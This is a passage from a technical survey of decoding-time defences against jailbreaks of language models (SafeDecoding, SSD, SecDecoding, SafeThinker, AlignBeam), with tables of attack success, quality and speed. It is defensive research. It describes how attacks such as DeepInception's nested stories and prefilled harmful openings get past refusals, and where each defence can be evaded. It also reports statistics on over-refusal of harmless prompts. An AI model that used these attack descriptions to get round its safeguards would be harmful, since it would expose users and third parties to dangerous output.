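The score for "Sure" is negative, so it can't be a probability. At α = 3, a token's score is negative whenever the safety model rates the token less than two thirds as likely as the main model does. Xu and colleagues write that they normalise the scores to add up to one, but they don't explain how they treat negative scores. In the example, the scores already add up to one, so dividing by their sum would leave the negative score unchanged. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest a softmax in a later description of the method.

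The choice of normalization doesn't affect greedy decoding, which picks "I" either way, but it does affect random sampling. A softmax gives "Sure" a 4 percent chance, while setting negative scores to zero removes it. The experiments use c = 5, which would add two tokens to the support. If both models gave these tokens almost no probability, their scores would be close to zero, but a softmax over the five scores would give each of them about a 12 percent chance.

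A strength of 3 makes the combination more likely to refuse than the safety model alone. Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 1 and the only alternative is "Sorry". With greedy decoding, the safety model alone would refuse if it gave "Sorry" a probability above one half, but SafeDecoding would refuse if that probability were above one sixth. This may explain why PAIR succeeds only 4 percent of the time against the combination.

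The same bias could ruin answers to harmless requests, but the support probably prevents much of this. If a user asks how to look after a wooden table, the main model ranks "Sorry" very low. The two lists are likely to share five ordinary openings long before the search reaches "Sorry", which would leave it outside the support. It then couldn't be chosen, however much the safety model favours it.

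Two steps are also more useful than one because many first tokens are ambiguous. "I" can lead to "I cannot" or to "I can help", and the second token often determines which.

### Results from 2024

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models released in 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used c = 5, α = 3 and m = 2, where m is the number of tokens the two models choose together. The table gives attack success rates for two of the five models, measured by searching responses for refusal phrases.

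| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Template | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The reductions on Vicuna are far too large to be chance, although GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used only 50 requests, so a rate of 4 percent means two responses. GPT-4's harm ratings agree with the phrase counts. The average ratings for the six attacks ranged from 3.62 to 4.92 out of 5 without SafeDecoding, and from 1.08 to 1.44 with it. Llama 2 had much less room for improvement.

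None of the six competing defences did as well as SafeDecoding on Vicuna overall. The closest was the filter that has the model check its own answers. Five of the attacks got past it only 4 to 16 percent of the time, but DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested stories, succeeded 88 percent of the time. On Llama 2, a defence that puts an example of a refusal in the prompt stopped all six attacks but cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96.

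SafeDecoding reduced quality much less. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. On Just-Eval, the helpfulness rating fell by about 4 percent on Vicuna and 5 percent on Llama 2. Neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely. Wang, Zhu and Cheng later found that SafeDecoding increased over-refusal.

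Results on the other three models were more mixed. On Falcon, success rates for the six attacks fell from 62–96 percent to 0–12 percent. Guanaco improved almost as much when measured by phrase count. Dolphin remained easy to attack. PAIR still succeeded 64 percent of the time, SAP30 65 percent and DeepInception 100 percent, and DeepInception's average harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. A minute of training on refusals doesn't seem to fully replace the safety training that Dolphin lacks.

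Xu and colleagues also asked whether each main model needs its own safety copy. They trained one version of Vicuna on refusals written by several models, then used it as the safety model for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. Under four of the attacks, success rates were within 4 percentage points of those with each model's own copy. All three models come from Meta's Llama family, though, so this doesn't show that a safety model works with an unrelated main model.

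Another test used the safety copy as a filter by asking it whether each prompt was a jailbreak. With this filter, AutoDAN succeeded against Vicuna 70 percent of the time and DeepInception 98 percent. The filter had almost no effect on Llama 2, because the copy often responded to the harmful request instead of answering the question. Using the copy's token probabilities clearly worked better than asking it to classify prompts, at least when it had been trained only on refusals.

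In ablations on Vicuna that vary one setting at a time, attack success falls as α, m and c rise, then levels off once α is at least 3, m at least 2 and c at least 7. The main experiments used c = 5, slightly below that range. Because attack success is stable within the range, an operator could vary α and m at random, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a way to frustrate attackers. The ablations measured attack success and harm but not answer quality, so they don't show how much the support and the short window each contribute to that quality.

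Replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling made the defence slightly weaker, and more so at higher values of p. Xu and colleagues attribute this to sampling still drawing harmful tokens that the rule has made less likely. That explanation fits a softmax, which leaves every token some probability, better than it fits setting negative scores to zero. But a harmful token can also keep a positive score, and so still be sampled, if the safety model assigns it enough probability.

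### The cost in time

The time ratio was 1.07 on Vicuna and 1.03 on Llama 2. It is low because the safety copy runs only twice, however long the response is. A 100-token response takes 100 forward passes of the main model and two of the safety copy. The copy's first pass takes longer than its second because it has to process the whole prompt. Running both models for every token would roughly double the computation.

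The overhead is therefore largest for short responses. Two extra passes add about 10 percent to a 20-token refusal but 0.4 percent to a 500-token answer. Xu and colleagues averaged the slowdown over 10 prompts from each attack and 20 harmless ones, so a service with mostly ordinary users might see a smaller slowdown than they measured.

Some of the other defences tested were faster. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly had a time ratio of only 1.01, but AutoDAN still succeeded 70 percent of the time on Vicuna. Having another model paraphrase each prompt was much slower, with ratios of 1.80 on Vicuna and 2.15 on Llama 2.

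### Why two tokens can be enough

Xu and colleagues chose a short window because earlier work on GCG had shown that a model that starts by agreeing to a harmful request usually goes on to fulfil it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a broader explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

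Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, an open model from Google, with the base versions, which have had no safety training. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to write harmful answers to 330 requests, then computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at each position in those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model did.

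A little algebra shows why training can stop there. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer, then

P(whole answer) = P(h₁) · P(rest of the answer, given h₁).

Reducing the first factor to almost zero makes the whole answer very unlikely, even if the second factor stays at one. Ordinary training does little to reduce the second factor. People who write example responses don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own responses, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that a penalty would discourage.

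Refusal openings also have a strong effect on models without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4 percent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", to 2.1 percent. The same two openings lowered the rate for Gemma's base version from 85.4 percent to 14.1 and 1.0 percent, respectively. These tests resemble SafeDecoding because they set the opening and let an unsafe model write the rest.

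Fine-tuning experiments give the most convincing evidence, because Qi and colleagues could intervene on the early tokens directly. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after only six training steps. The distributions of the first few tokens changed the most. They then repeated this kind of training with a strong penalty for changing the distributions of the first five tokens and a much weaker one for later tokens. With these penalties, the model kept most of its refusals, and attack success ended at 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without them.

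### Refusals that turn into answers

The shallowness of safety alignment makes a short window effective but also limits its protection. After the second token, the main model generates the rest of the response alone, still influenced by the jailbreak. Xu and colleagues report that in rare cases the model first refuses a harmful request and then complies.

The paper gives an example of Guanaco's response to a DeepInception attack. The prompt asks for a science-fiction story in several layers, whose characters work out how to build a weapon for an assassination. The model first apologises that it can't write a story with so many characters, which rejects the story format but not the harmful request. It then offers a general overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon and starts on the first layer.

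Phrase matching misses this failure because the response contains an apology. With SafeDecoding, DeepInception's success rate on Guanaco fell from 100 to 2 percent as measured by phrase matching, but the average harm score assigned by GPT-4 only fell from 4.34 to 2.54. On Vicuna, the harm score for the same attack was 1.08. Phrase matching is therefore less trustworthy for Guanaco, and for any defence that makes responses start with an apology.

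Prefilling attacks exploit the same weakness by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. When Qi and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2, the attack succeeded 42.1 percent of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0 percent with forty. Wang, Zhu and Cheng later tested SafeDecoding against such attacks. They say that defences of this kind still leave most models without deep safety alignment, the ability to recover after a harmful start.

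A longer window would take more time and, as Xu and colleagues warn, could make answers to harmless requests too cautious. Raising m above 2 also brought little improvement on Vicuna. The safety copy may not help much later in a response, since it was trained only on responses that are refusals from the first word.

Training can teach a model to refuse partway through a response. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a response begins with harmful text and then switches to a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. After this training, attacks that prefilled the first 5 to 40 tokens of a response succeeded only 2.8 to 4.5 percent of the time. The GCG attack's success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent. In a test of general answer quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

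*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepens refusals further by taking a common method, training on pairs of good and bad answers, and presenting the training material in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version, averaged over three models.

Even models with shallow refusals seem to retain some information about harm deep into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examines the model's internal state at that point. This state made harmful and harmless responses easy to tell apart, increasingly so as the response went on. The state at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal.

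## Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding: a small safety model that also speeds up generation

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), which Wang, Zhu and Cheng presented in November 2025, keeps a small safety model active for the whole response. A safety model that has learned to recover from a harmful opening can help only if it stays active after the first two tokens. Running a second model throughout normally slows generation, but SSD generates text faster than the main model does alone because the safety model also drafts tokens for the main model to check.

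### Drafting and checking

Speculative sampling is a standard way to speed up a large language model. A small draft model writes a few tokens, one after another. The large model then computes its own next-token distributions at all of those positions in a single forward pass, which takes little longer than a pass for one token. Google uses speculative sampling in Google Search's AI Overviews, according to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Most of the common software for running language models supports it.

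Let d(x) be the draft model's probability for a token and p(x) the large model's. A drafted token x survives with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)). At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates higher than the draft model does, in proportion to p(x) − d(x). In this example with three tokens, the draft model overrates A:

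| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, d | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Large model, p | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of surviving if drafted | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The total probabilities exactly match the large model's, so the speedup does not reduce quality. Greedy decoding uses a simpler test that accepts a draft token only if it is the large model's top token.

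Exactness also means that the draft model's safety has no effect on the output. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and paired it with an unchanged Llama model under greedy decoding. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model. A safer draft model would not change the output either, so SSD has to change the distribution that the drafts are checked against.

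Some faster variants of speculative sampling accept drafts that the exact test would reject, so the draft model's behavior affects the output. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these variants with Qwen3-8B as the large model and a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model that was far easier to jailbreak. On average, the variants kept 91 percent of the large model's advantage over the draft model in coding and mathematics, but only 74 percent of its advantage in resisting attacks. SSD uses the same effect to make the output safer, with a draft model that is safer than the large one.

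### Why one fixed strength failed

Wang, Zhu and Cheng first tried SafeDecoding's rule with TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, in place of the safety-tuned copy of the main model, Llama 2 13B. No single value of α gave acceptable results on both school mathematics problems and attacks in which the attacker starts a harmful answer for the model. Mathematics results fell sharply at high values, and the model continued the harmful answers at low ones.

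Unlike SafeDecoding's copy, TinyLlama is much worse at arithmetic than the main model. SafeDecoding's support makes this problem worse because it keeps only tokens that rank high in both models. If TinyLlama ranks the correct next digit low, the rule can exclude that digit at any strength.

### The match ratio

SSD has one setting for harmless requests and another for harmful ones, and chooses between them by how often it accepts draft tokens from TinyLlama, the safety model. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and SSD checks them against the combined distribution. The match ratio is the share of accepted drafts among seven consecutive output tokens. On harmless requests, both models tend to begin a helpful answer, so the ratio is high. On a successful jailbreak, the main model complies while the safety model drafts a refusal, so the ratio drops, most clearly near the start of the response.

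With the values for Llama 2, generation goes as follows:

1. The response starts in the intersection setting. The support is the set of top-ranked tokens that both models share, at least ten of them. If none of the main model's very top tokens is in that set, SSD uses the main model's own top ten instead, which protects the correct digit in a sum. The strength is 0.3, so the main model has 70 percent of the weight.
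2. After seven tokens, SSD computes the match ratio and compares it with a threshold of 0.6. At least five of the seven tokens must be accepted drafts for SSD to stay in this setting.
3. If the ratio is too low, SSD moves to the union setting. The support becomes the top ten tokens of each model together, and the strength rises to 0.8, which leaves the main model 20 percent of the weight.
4. SSD repeats the test every seven tokens. The threshold falls by 0.1 each time the setting stays the same and returns to 0.6 after a switch.

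The threshold falls because the two models agree more as the text gets longer, whatever it is about. (The pseudocode in the paper has the comparison in step 2 the wrong way round, which anyone implementing the method should correct.)

Suppose a harmful answer has already begun, and the main model wants to continue with "First" while the safety model wants to break off with "I cannot". With assumed probabilities, the scores are:

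| | First | I |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Safety model | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Score in the intersection setting | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Score in the union setting | 0.26 | 0.56 |

In the intersection setting, the harmful answer continues, and "I" might not even be in the support because the main model ranks it so low. In the union setting, the response turns into a refusal.

SSD's first test comes after seven tokens, so it can write several words of a harmful answer before it reacts. It therefore depends on a safety model that can refuse partway through a response. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained TinyLlama to do this, using recovery examples from Qi, Panda and colleagues.

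The strength in the intersection setting is also supposed to fall by 0.15 per test, down to a minimum of 0.3. This affects only Vicuna, which refuses less readily and starts at 0.45, because Llama 2 starts at the minimum. Vicuna's strength in the union setting is 2, which pushes the output further towards refusal than the safety model alone would.

The match ratio has two weaknesses as a warning signal. First, it compares the safety model with a combination that already contains the safety model. A higher strength in the intersection setting therefore raises the ratio even on harmful requests, and SSD may fail to switch to the union setting. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng raised that strength from 0.3 to 0.6 on Llama 2 7B, attacks with a prefilled opening succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, up from 5.8 percent in the main results, although the gibberish attack GCG succeeded less often. Second, the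 ratio falls for any kind of disagreement. If TinyLlama gets a sum wrong, the mismatch can trigger the union setting, which then gives TinyLlama most of the influence over the answer. An attacker who knows the rule could also try to keep the ratio high.

### Prefilled openings

The main test used the 330 harmful requests and answers from the study by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Wang, Zhu and Cheng started each response with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the harmful answer and let the model continue. A judge model, Qwen-max, rated the responses. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Fine-tuned" means the main model was trained on the recovery examples and used without a second model.

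| Main model | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| | SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.2 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| | SSD | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 25.2 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| | SafeDecoding | 25.2 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| | SSD | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Vicuna | None | 68.2 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| | SafeDecoding | 64.6 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
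| | Fine-tuned | 20.6 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| | SSD | 10.9 | 10.3 | 14.6 |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. SSD came close to direct fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B and clearly outperformed it on Vicuna, possibly because the strength was high there.

The comparison with SafeDecoding is a little unfair because TinyLlama was trained on examples with the same structure as the test, whereas SafeDecoding's copy was trained only on responses that refuse from the first word. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from TinyLlama's training and how much from the switching rule.

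On ordinary jailbreaks the order reverses, and SafeDecoding defends better than SSD. GCG succeeded 86 percent of the time against undefended Vicuna, 10 percent with SSD and 0 percent with SafeDecoding. PAIR succeeded 80, 18 and 4 percent of the time. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that SSD does worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. Another likely reason is that SafeDecoding intervenes most strongly on the first two tokens, while SSD starts in its mildest setting.

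### Speed and answer quality

SSD's time ratio was 0.92 on Vicuna, 0.89 on Llama 2 7B and 0.71 on Llama 2 13B, so the largest model needed 29 percent less time per token. SafeDecoding slightly slowed all three. SSD's gain grows with the size of the main model because each pass it saves would have taken longer. The baseline is the main model without acceleration, so an operator who already uses speculative sampling might gain nothing or lose some speed, since SSD accepts fewer drafts whenever the two models disagree about safety.

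SSD barely changed ratings for ordinary answers. Helpfulness on Just-Eval fell from 4.15 to 4.08 for Llama 2 7B and from 4.40 to 4.36 for the 13B model. Math scores fell more. On GSM8K, scored by word overlap, the 13B model dropped from 32.3 to 26.5 with SSD but only to 31.5 with SafeDecoding. The 7B model lost only about 2 points with SSD. This pattern is consistent with the problem SSD was meant to solve, which is that TinyLlama's influence can do more harm when the main model is much more capable than TinyLlama.

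Over-refusal is SSD's best result. On XSTest, with Llama 2 7B as the main model, the share of harmless prompts refused was:

| Defence | According to a judge | By phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 29.6% | 49.2% |

These main models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Wang, Zhu and Cheng also tried Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, with a 1-billion-parameter safety model from the same family. Attacks that prefilled the first 20 tokens of the response succeeded 49.8 percent of the time without a defence and about 6 percent with SSD. SSD also lowered the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 75.2. Direct fine-tuning stopped more attacks but cut the GSM8K score to 10.3. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test models larger than 13 billion parameters.

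### SecDecoding: carrying over a difference between two small models

TinyLlama's mistakes get into SSD's output because SSD mixes its probabilities directly with the main model's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, avoid this by using two small models, one ordinary and one tuned to refuse harmful requests, so that most of their shared mistakes cancel. The rule is that of DExperts, with the ordinary small model in place of the anti-expert and a strength that changes at every token t:

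α = 10 · (1 − e^(−10d)) · e^(−0.05(t−1)).

Here d is the sum of the differences between the two small models' probabilities for a fixed list of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", leaving out tokens that are very unlikely under both models. The strength at the first token is about 1 if d is 0.01 and 9.9 if d is 0.5. At a strength of 9.9, a token that is twice as likely under the safe model becomes roughly a thousand times more likely relative to the others. The last factor shrinks the strength to less than a tenth of its initial size by the 50th token. Once the strength is practically zero, SecDecoding stops and the main model continues alone.

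Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on Qwen2-7B from 68 to 1 percent, compared with 13 percent for SafeDecoding. On a version of Qwen2-72B whose developer had removed its refusals, it lowered the rate from 88 to 8 percent, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 79. With Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the rates on two Llama 3 models, also with their refusals removed, were 3 and 12 percent.

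These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. Wang, Liu and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per response and counted an attack as failed if the text contained a refusal phrase. SecDecoding raises the probability of those phrases, and a 32-token response often ends before a model could apologise and then comply. The main tests also left out prefilled openings, where SecDecoding might do badly because its effect weakens with every token.

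Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But it lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 66.2 to 54.4 percent.

SecDecoding runs three models at every step until it stops, so without drafting its time ratios were about 1.5 on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.1 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When the tuned small model also drafted tokens, as in SSD, the ratios fell to 0.66 and 1.00.

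An independent test on newer models was much less favourable. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent jailbreaks, several of them aimed at a model's written reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, SecDecoding reduced the average attack success rate from 65 to 22 percent but raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 1 to 42 percent. On a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, it had no benefit, with a success rate of 53 percent compared with 51 percent without it. With SafeDecoding, the success rate was 32 percent on the Qwen model and 9 percent on the DeepSeek model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, so they had little reason to tune them carefully, but neither method seems to transfer reliably between models.

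Their own method, SafeSpec, combines drafting with a classifier, a small network that reads the main model's internal state after each drafted passage. If the classifier flags the passage as unsafe, the program deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the draft model write 20 alternatives and keeps the one the classifier rates safest. Attack success fell to 7 percent on both models, wrongful refusals were 10 and 12 percent, and ordinary tasks ran about twice as fast as without drafting. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not test SSD.

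### SafeThinker: handing control to the safety model

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returns to a safety model of the same size as the main one. The safety model is a fine-tuned copy of the main model, as in SafeDecoding, but it learned from recovery examples, as SSD's TinyLlama did. Because the two models are the same size, the method doesn't have to manage a gap in ability between them, but it also can't use drafting to speed up generation.

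A classifier attached to the main model first sorts each request. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Clearly harmless ones go to the copy, which answers them alone. For uncertain requests, the two models choose the first two tokens together, in these steps:

1. Find a set of top-ranked tokens that both models share, at least five.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two models' probabilities on that set. It is 1 if the probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if the models favour entirely different tokens.
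3. If the similarity is below 0.2, take the safety model's top token. Otherwise sample from a mixture in which the safety model has 80 percent of the weight.

A jailbroken main model might give "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the safety model gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the similarity is 0.33 and decoding mixes the two models' distributions. If it gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60, the similarity is 0.17 and the next token comes from the safety model alone.

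The handover seems to matter little. With the threshold at zero, so the models always mix, attacks that prefilled the first 10 tokens of the response succeeded 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent at the normal threshold. A mixture that gives the safety model 80 percent of the weight already follows that model in most cases.

Fang and colleagues also tested the parts of SafeThinker separately, on Llama 3 8B with prefilled openings of 20 tokens:

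| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 78.8% |
| Full SafeThinker | 5.5% |
| Combination rule for every request, no classifier | 7.9% |
| Safety copy alone for every request | 0.6% |

The third row is close to SafeDecoding with a better-trained copy, still limited to two tokens. SafeDecoding with its usual copy let more than 80 percent of these attacks through, so most of the improvement comes from training the safety model to recover. The same is probably true of SSD. The copy alone resisted this attack best, so the combination only weakened the defense here. The combination did help against other jailbreaks, such as DeepInception, which succeeded 6.6 percent of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system.

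SafeThinker reduced quality and speed only slightly. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 6.39, compared with 5.80 under SafeDecoding, and the time per token stayed close to that of the undefended model. But when tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier sent all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 152 of 160 MT-Bench requests to the retrained copy, so most users would get their answers from that copy. The operator also has to fine-tune and store a set of added weights for every main model. SSD avoids this by using a small safety model.

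The protection was also weaker on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model that Fang and colleagues tried. Attacks that prefilled the first 20 tokens of the response succeeded 32.1 percent of the time both without a defence and with SafeDecoding, and 13.6 percent of the time with SafeThinker.

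## AlignBeam: borrowing safety from a model with a different vocabulary

SafeDecoding and Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding both need a safety model that uses the main model's vocabulary. A hospital or bank running a specialist model may not have one, because the best safety model available may come from another developer and split text into different tokens. AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues published in June 2026, translates the safety model's tokens into the main model's during decoding, so the two models can come from different families.

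### How specialist training weakens refusals

Developers usually make specialist models by further training a general one on medical, legal or financial text. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) suspect that most well-meaning developers don't realise this can weaken refusals.

The damage varies widely between models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on topics like covert poisoning and lethal overdoses. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of them. One medical model built on Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent, and another to 4.8 percent. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finance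 version of Gemma 2 complied with 71.8 percent of harmful financial requests, compared with 8.5 percent for a finance version of Llama 2.

Some models lose little or no safety when fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on such tasks, and the two with 8 billion parameters ended up about as safe as they began. They also found that some apparent losses of safety were losses of coherence. A model trained on multiple-choice science questions answered safety questions with single letters, and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated many of those letters unsafe.

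### Translating tokens through text

Other methods also combine models with different vocabularies. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) lets each model keep its own tokens but requires the models' outputs to spell the same text. Another approach, used as a baseline in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, merges the vocabularies into one list and sets each model's probability to zero for tokens it lacks. Chan and colleagues combine models byte by byte.

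AlignBeam also goes through text, but only for the tokens that the safety model considers likely. Each mixed step works like this:

1. Take the safety model's 50 most likely next tokens.
2. Convert each one to text, and split that text into the main model's tokens.
3. If the result is a single token x, give it the score α·p_safe(x) + (1 − α)·p_main(x). If it is several tokens, leave it out.
4. Rescale the scores so that they add up to one.

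Suppose a harmful request has just arrived and α is 0.5. "I" is one token in both vocabularies, but the main model splits "Unfortunately" into "Un" and "fortunately". With assumed probabilities, the first step gives:

| Main model's token | Safety model | Main model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.44 |
| Un + fortunately | 0.25 | 0.01 for "Un" | left out | 0 |
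| Here | not in the top 50 | 0.25 | left out | 0 |

AlignBeam drops the safety model's second choice, "Unfortunately", because it splits into more than one token in the main model's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12 percent of the safety model's tokens don't map to a single token. A variant of AlignBeam gives the score to the first piece instead, so "Un" would get 0.13 before rescaling. The main model might then continue with "fortunately", but it could also write "Under".

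This time, "Here" disappears because the main model can choose only among tokens that the safety model proposes, even if it gives another token a much higher probability. Within that list, the rule is an ordinary mixture, which barely helped in the three-token example at the start. Mixing can work in this case because the safety model often puts nearly all its probability on one way to begin its refusal, while an untrained or specialist model spreads its probability over many openings. With equal weights, the more concentrated distribution usually determines the choice.

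The rest of AlignBeam is a search over candidate responses. The K highest-scoring first tokens each start a candidate, and the two models together extend each candidate to N tokens. The main model alone then finishes each one. A judge model rates the finished candidates for harm from 1 to 5, and the program returns the one with the lowest rating. The paper also sets a pass mark of 2.5, but it has no effect on the output, because the program returns the lowest-rated candidate whether or not it passes.

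If an opening contains a refusal, the program allows only N + 20 more tokens, because models without chat training tend to ramble after refusing. The limit probably also cuts off some responses that would have complied after refusing.

### Five main models

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, as the safety model throughout. It ran under a short safety prompt and also served as the judge. The usual settings were α = 0.5, K = 3 and N = 6, where N is the number of mixed tokens. The maths model needed N = 20, because with N = 6 it refused and then answered anyway.

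The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused without and with AlignBeam, using phrase matching to detect refusals. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly direct requests, while WildJailbreak hides harmful requests inside several sentences of misleading context.

| Main model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
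| MedLlama-3-8B, medical | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, same vocabulary | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The gains on direct requests were large even without the pair that shares a vocabulary. The AdvBench average for the remaining pairs rose from 24.6 to 90.4 percent. The method also worked on a main model with 70 billion parameters, raising AdvBench refusals from 16.4 to 87.3 percent.

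Chawla and colleagues' judge scores suggest that AlignBeam's real improvement is smaller than the phrase-matching gains, which they call a lower bound. The judge rated 54.2 percent of HarmBench responses harmless without AlignBeam and 89.2 percent with it, a gain of 35 points, compared with 50.5 by phrase matching. On AdvBench the gain was about 31 points, compared with 53. Much of the difference comes from incoherent answers by the unprotected models.

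Phrase matching can also miss nearly all of the benefit. When a chat version of Llama served as the safety model, AdvBench refusals appeared to fall from 17.5 to 7.1 percent, but the judge rated 99.6 percent of the responses harmless. Llama's refusals use wording that the phrase list doesn't include.

Chawla and colleagues also use this explanation for the finance model's lower score on WildJailbreak, and write that the judge found the model safer. But in their table the judge's score also falls, from 43.2 to 41.4 percent. AlignBeam doesn't seem to help that model against these attacks.

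The AlignBeam paper attributes the weak WildJailbreak results to mixing only the first six tokens, since a long prompt can lead to harmful text after that. But the maths model had 20 mixed tokens and improved by only 3.5 points. A likelier reason is that many of these prompts also jailbreak the safety model. AlignBeam even made the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B less safe, cutting the share of WildJailbreak prompts it handled correctly from 62.2 to 52.0 percent.

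Most of these experiments don't directly test whether AlignBeam can restore refusals that specialist training has removed. Two of the five main models are general models without safety training, and DeepSeek-Math never learned to refuse either. A closer test used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B after further training on questions about wealth management. That training did little damage to the model's safety. The judge's score for the model stayed at 95.2 percent on HarmBench and fell from 83.6 to 75.7 on Sorry-Bench, a broader set of unsafe requests.

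AlignBeam brought the Sorry-Bench score back up to 85.0 percent. It also cut the WildJailbreak score from 81.4 to 62.9 percent, and the protected model refused 53 of 100 harmless requests. An operator would probably be better off running that model without AlignBeam.

### Mixing and candidate search

AlignBeam mixes the models' distributions and chooses among several candidates. Chawla and colleagues varied the settings on the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, and the results suggest that most of AlignBeam's effect comes from the mixing.

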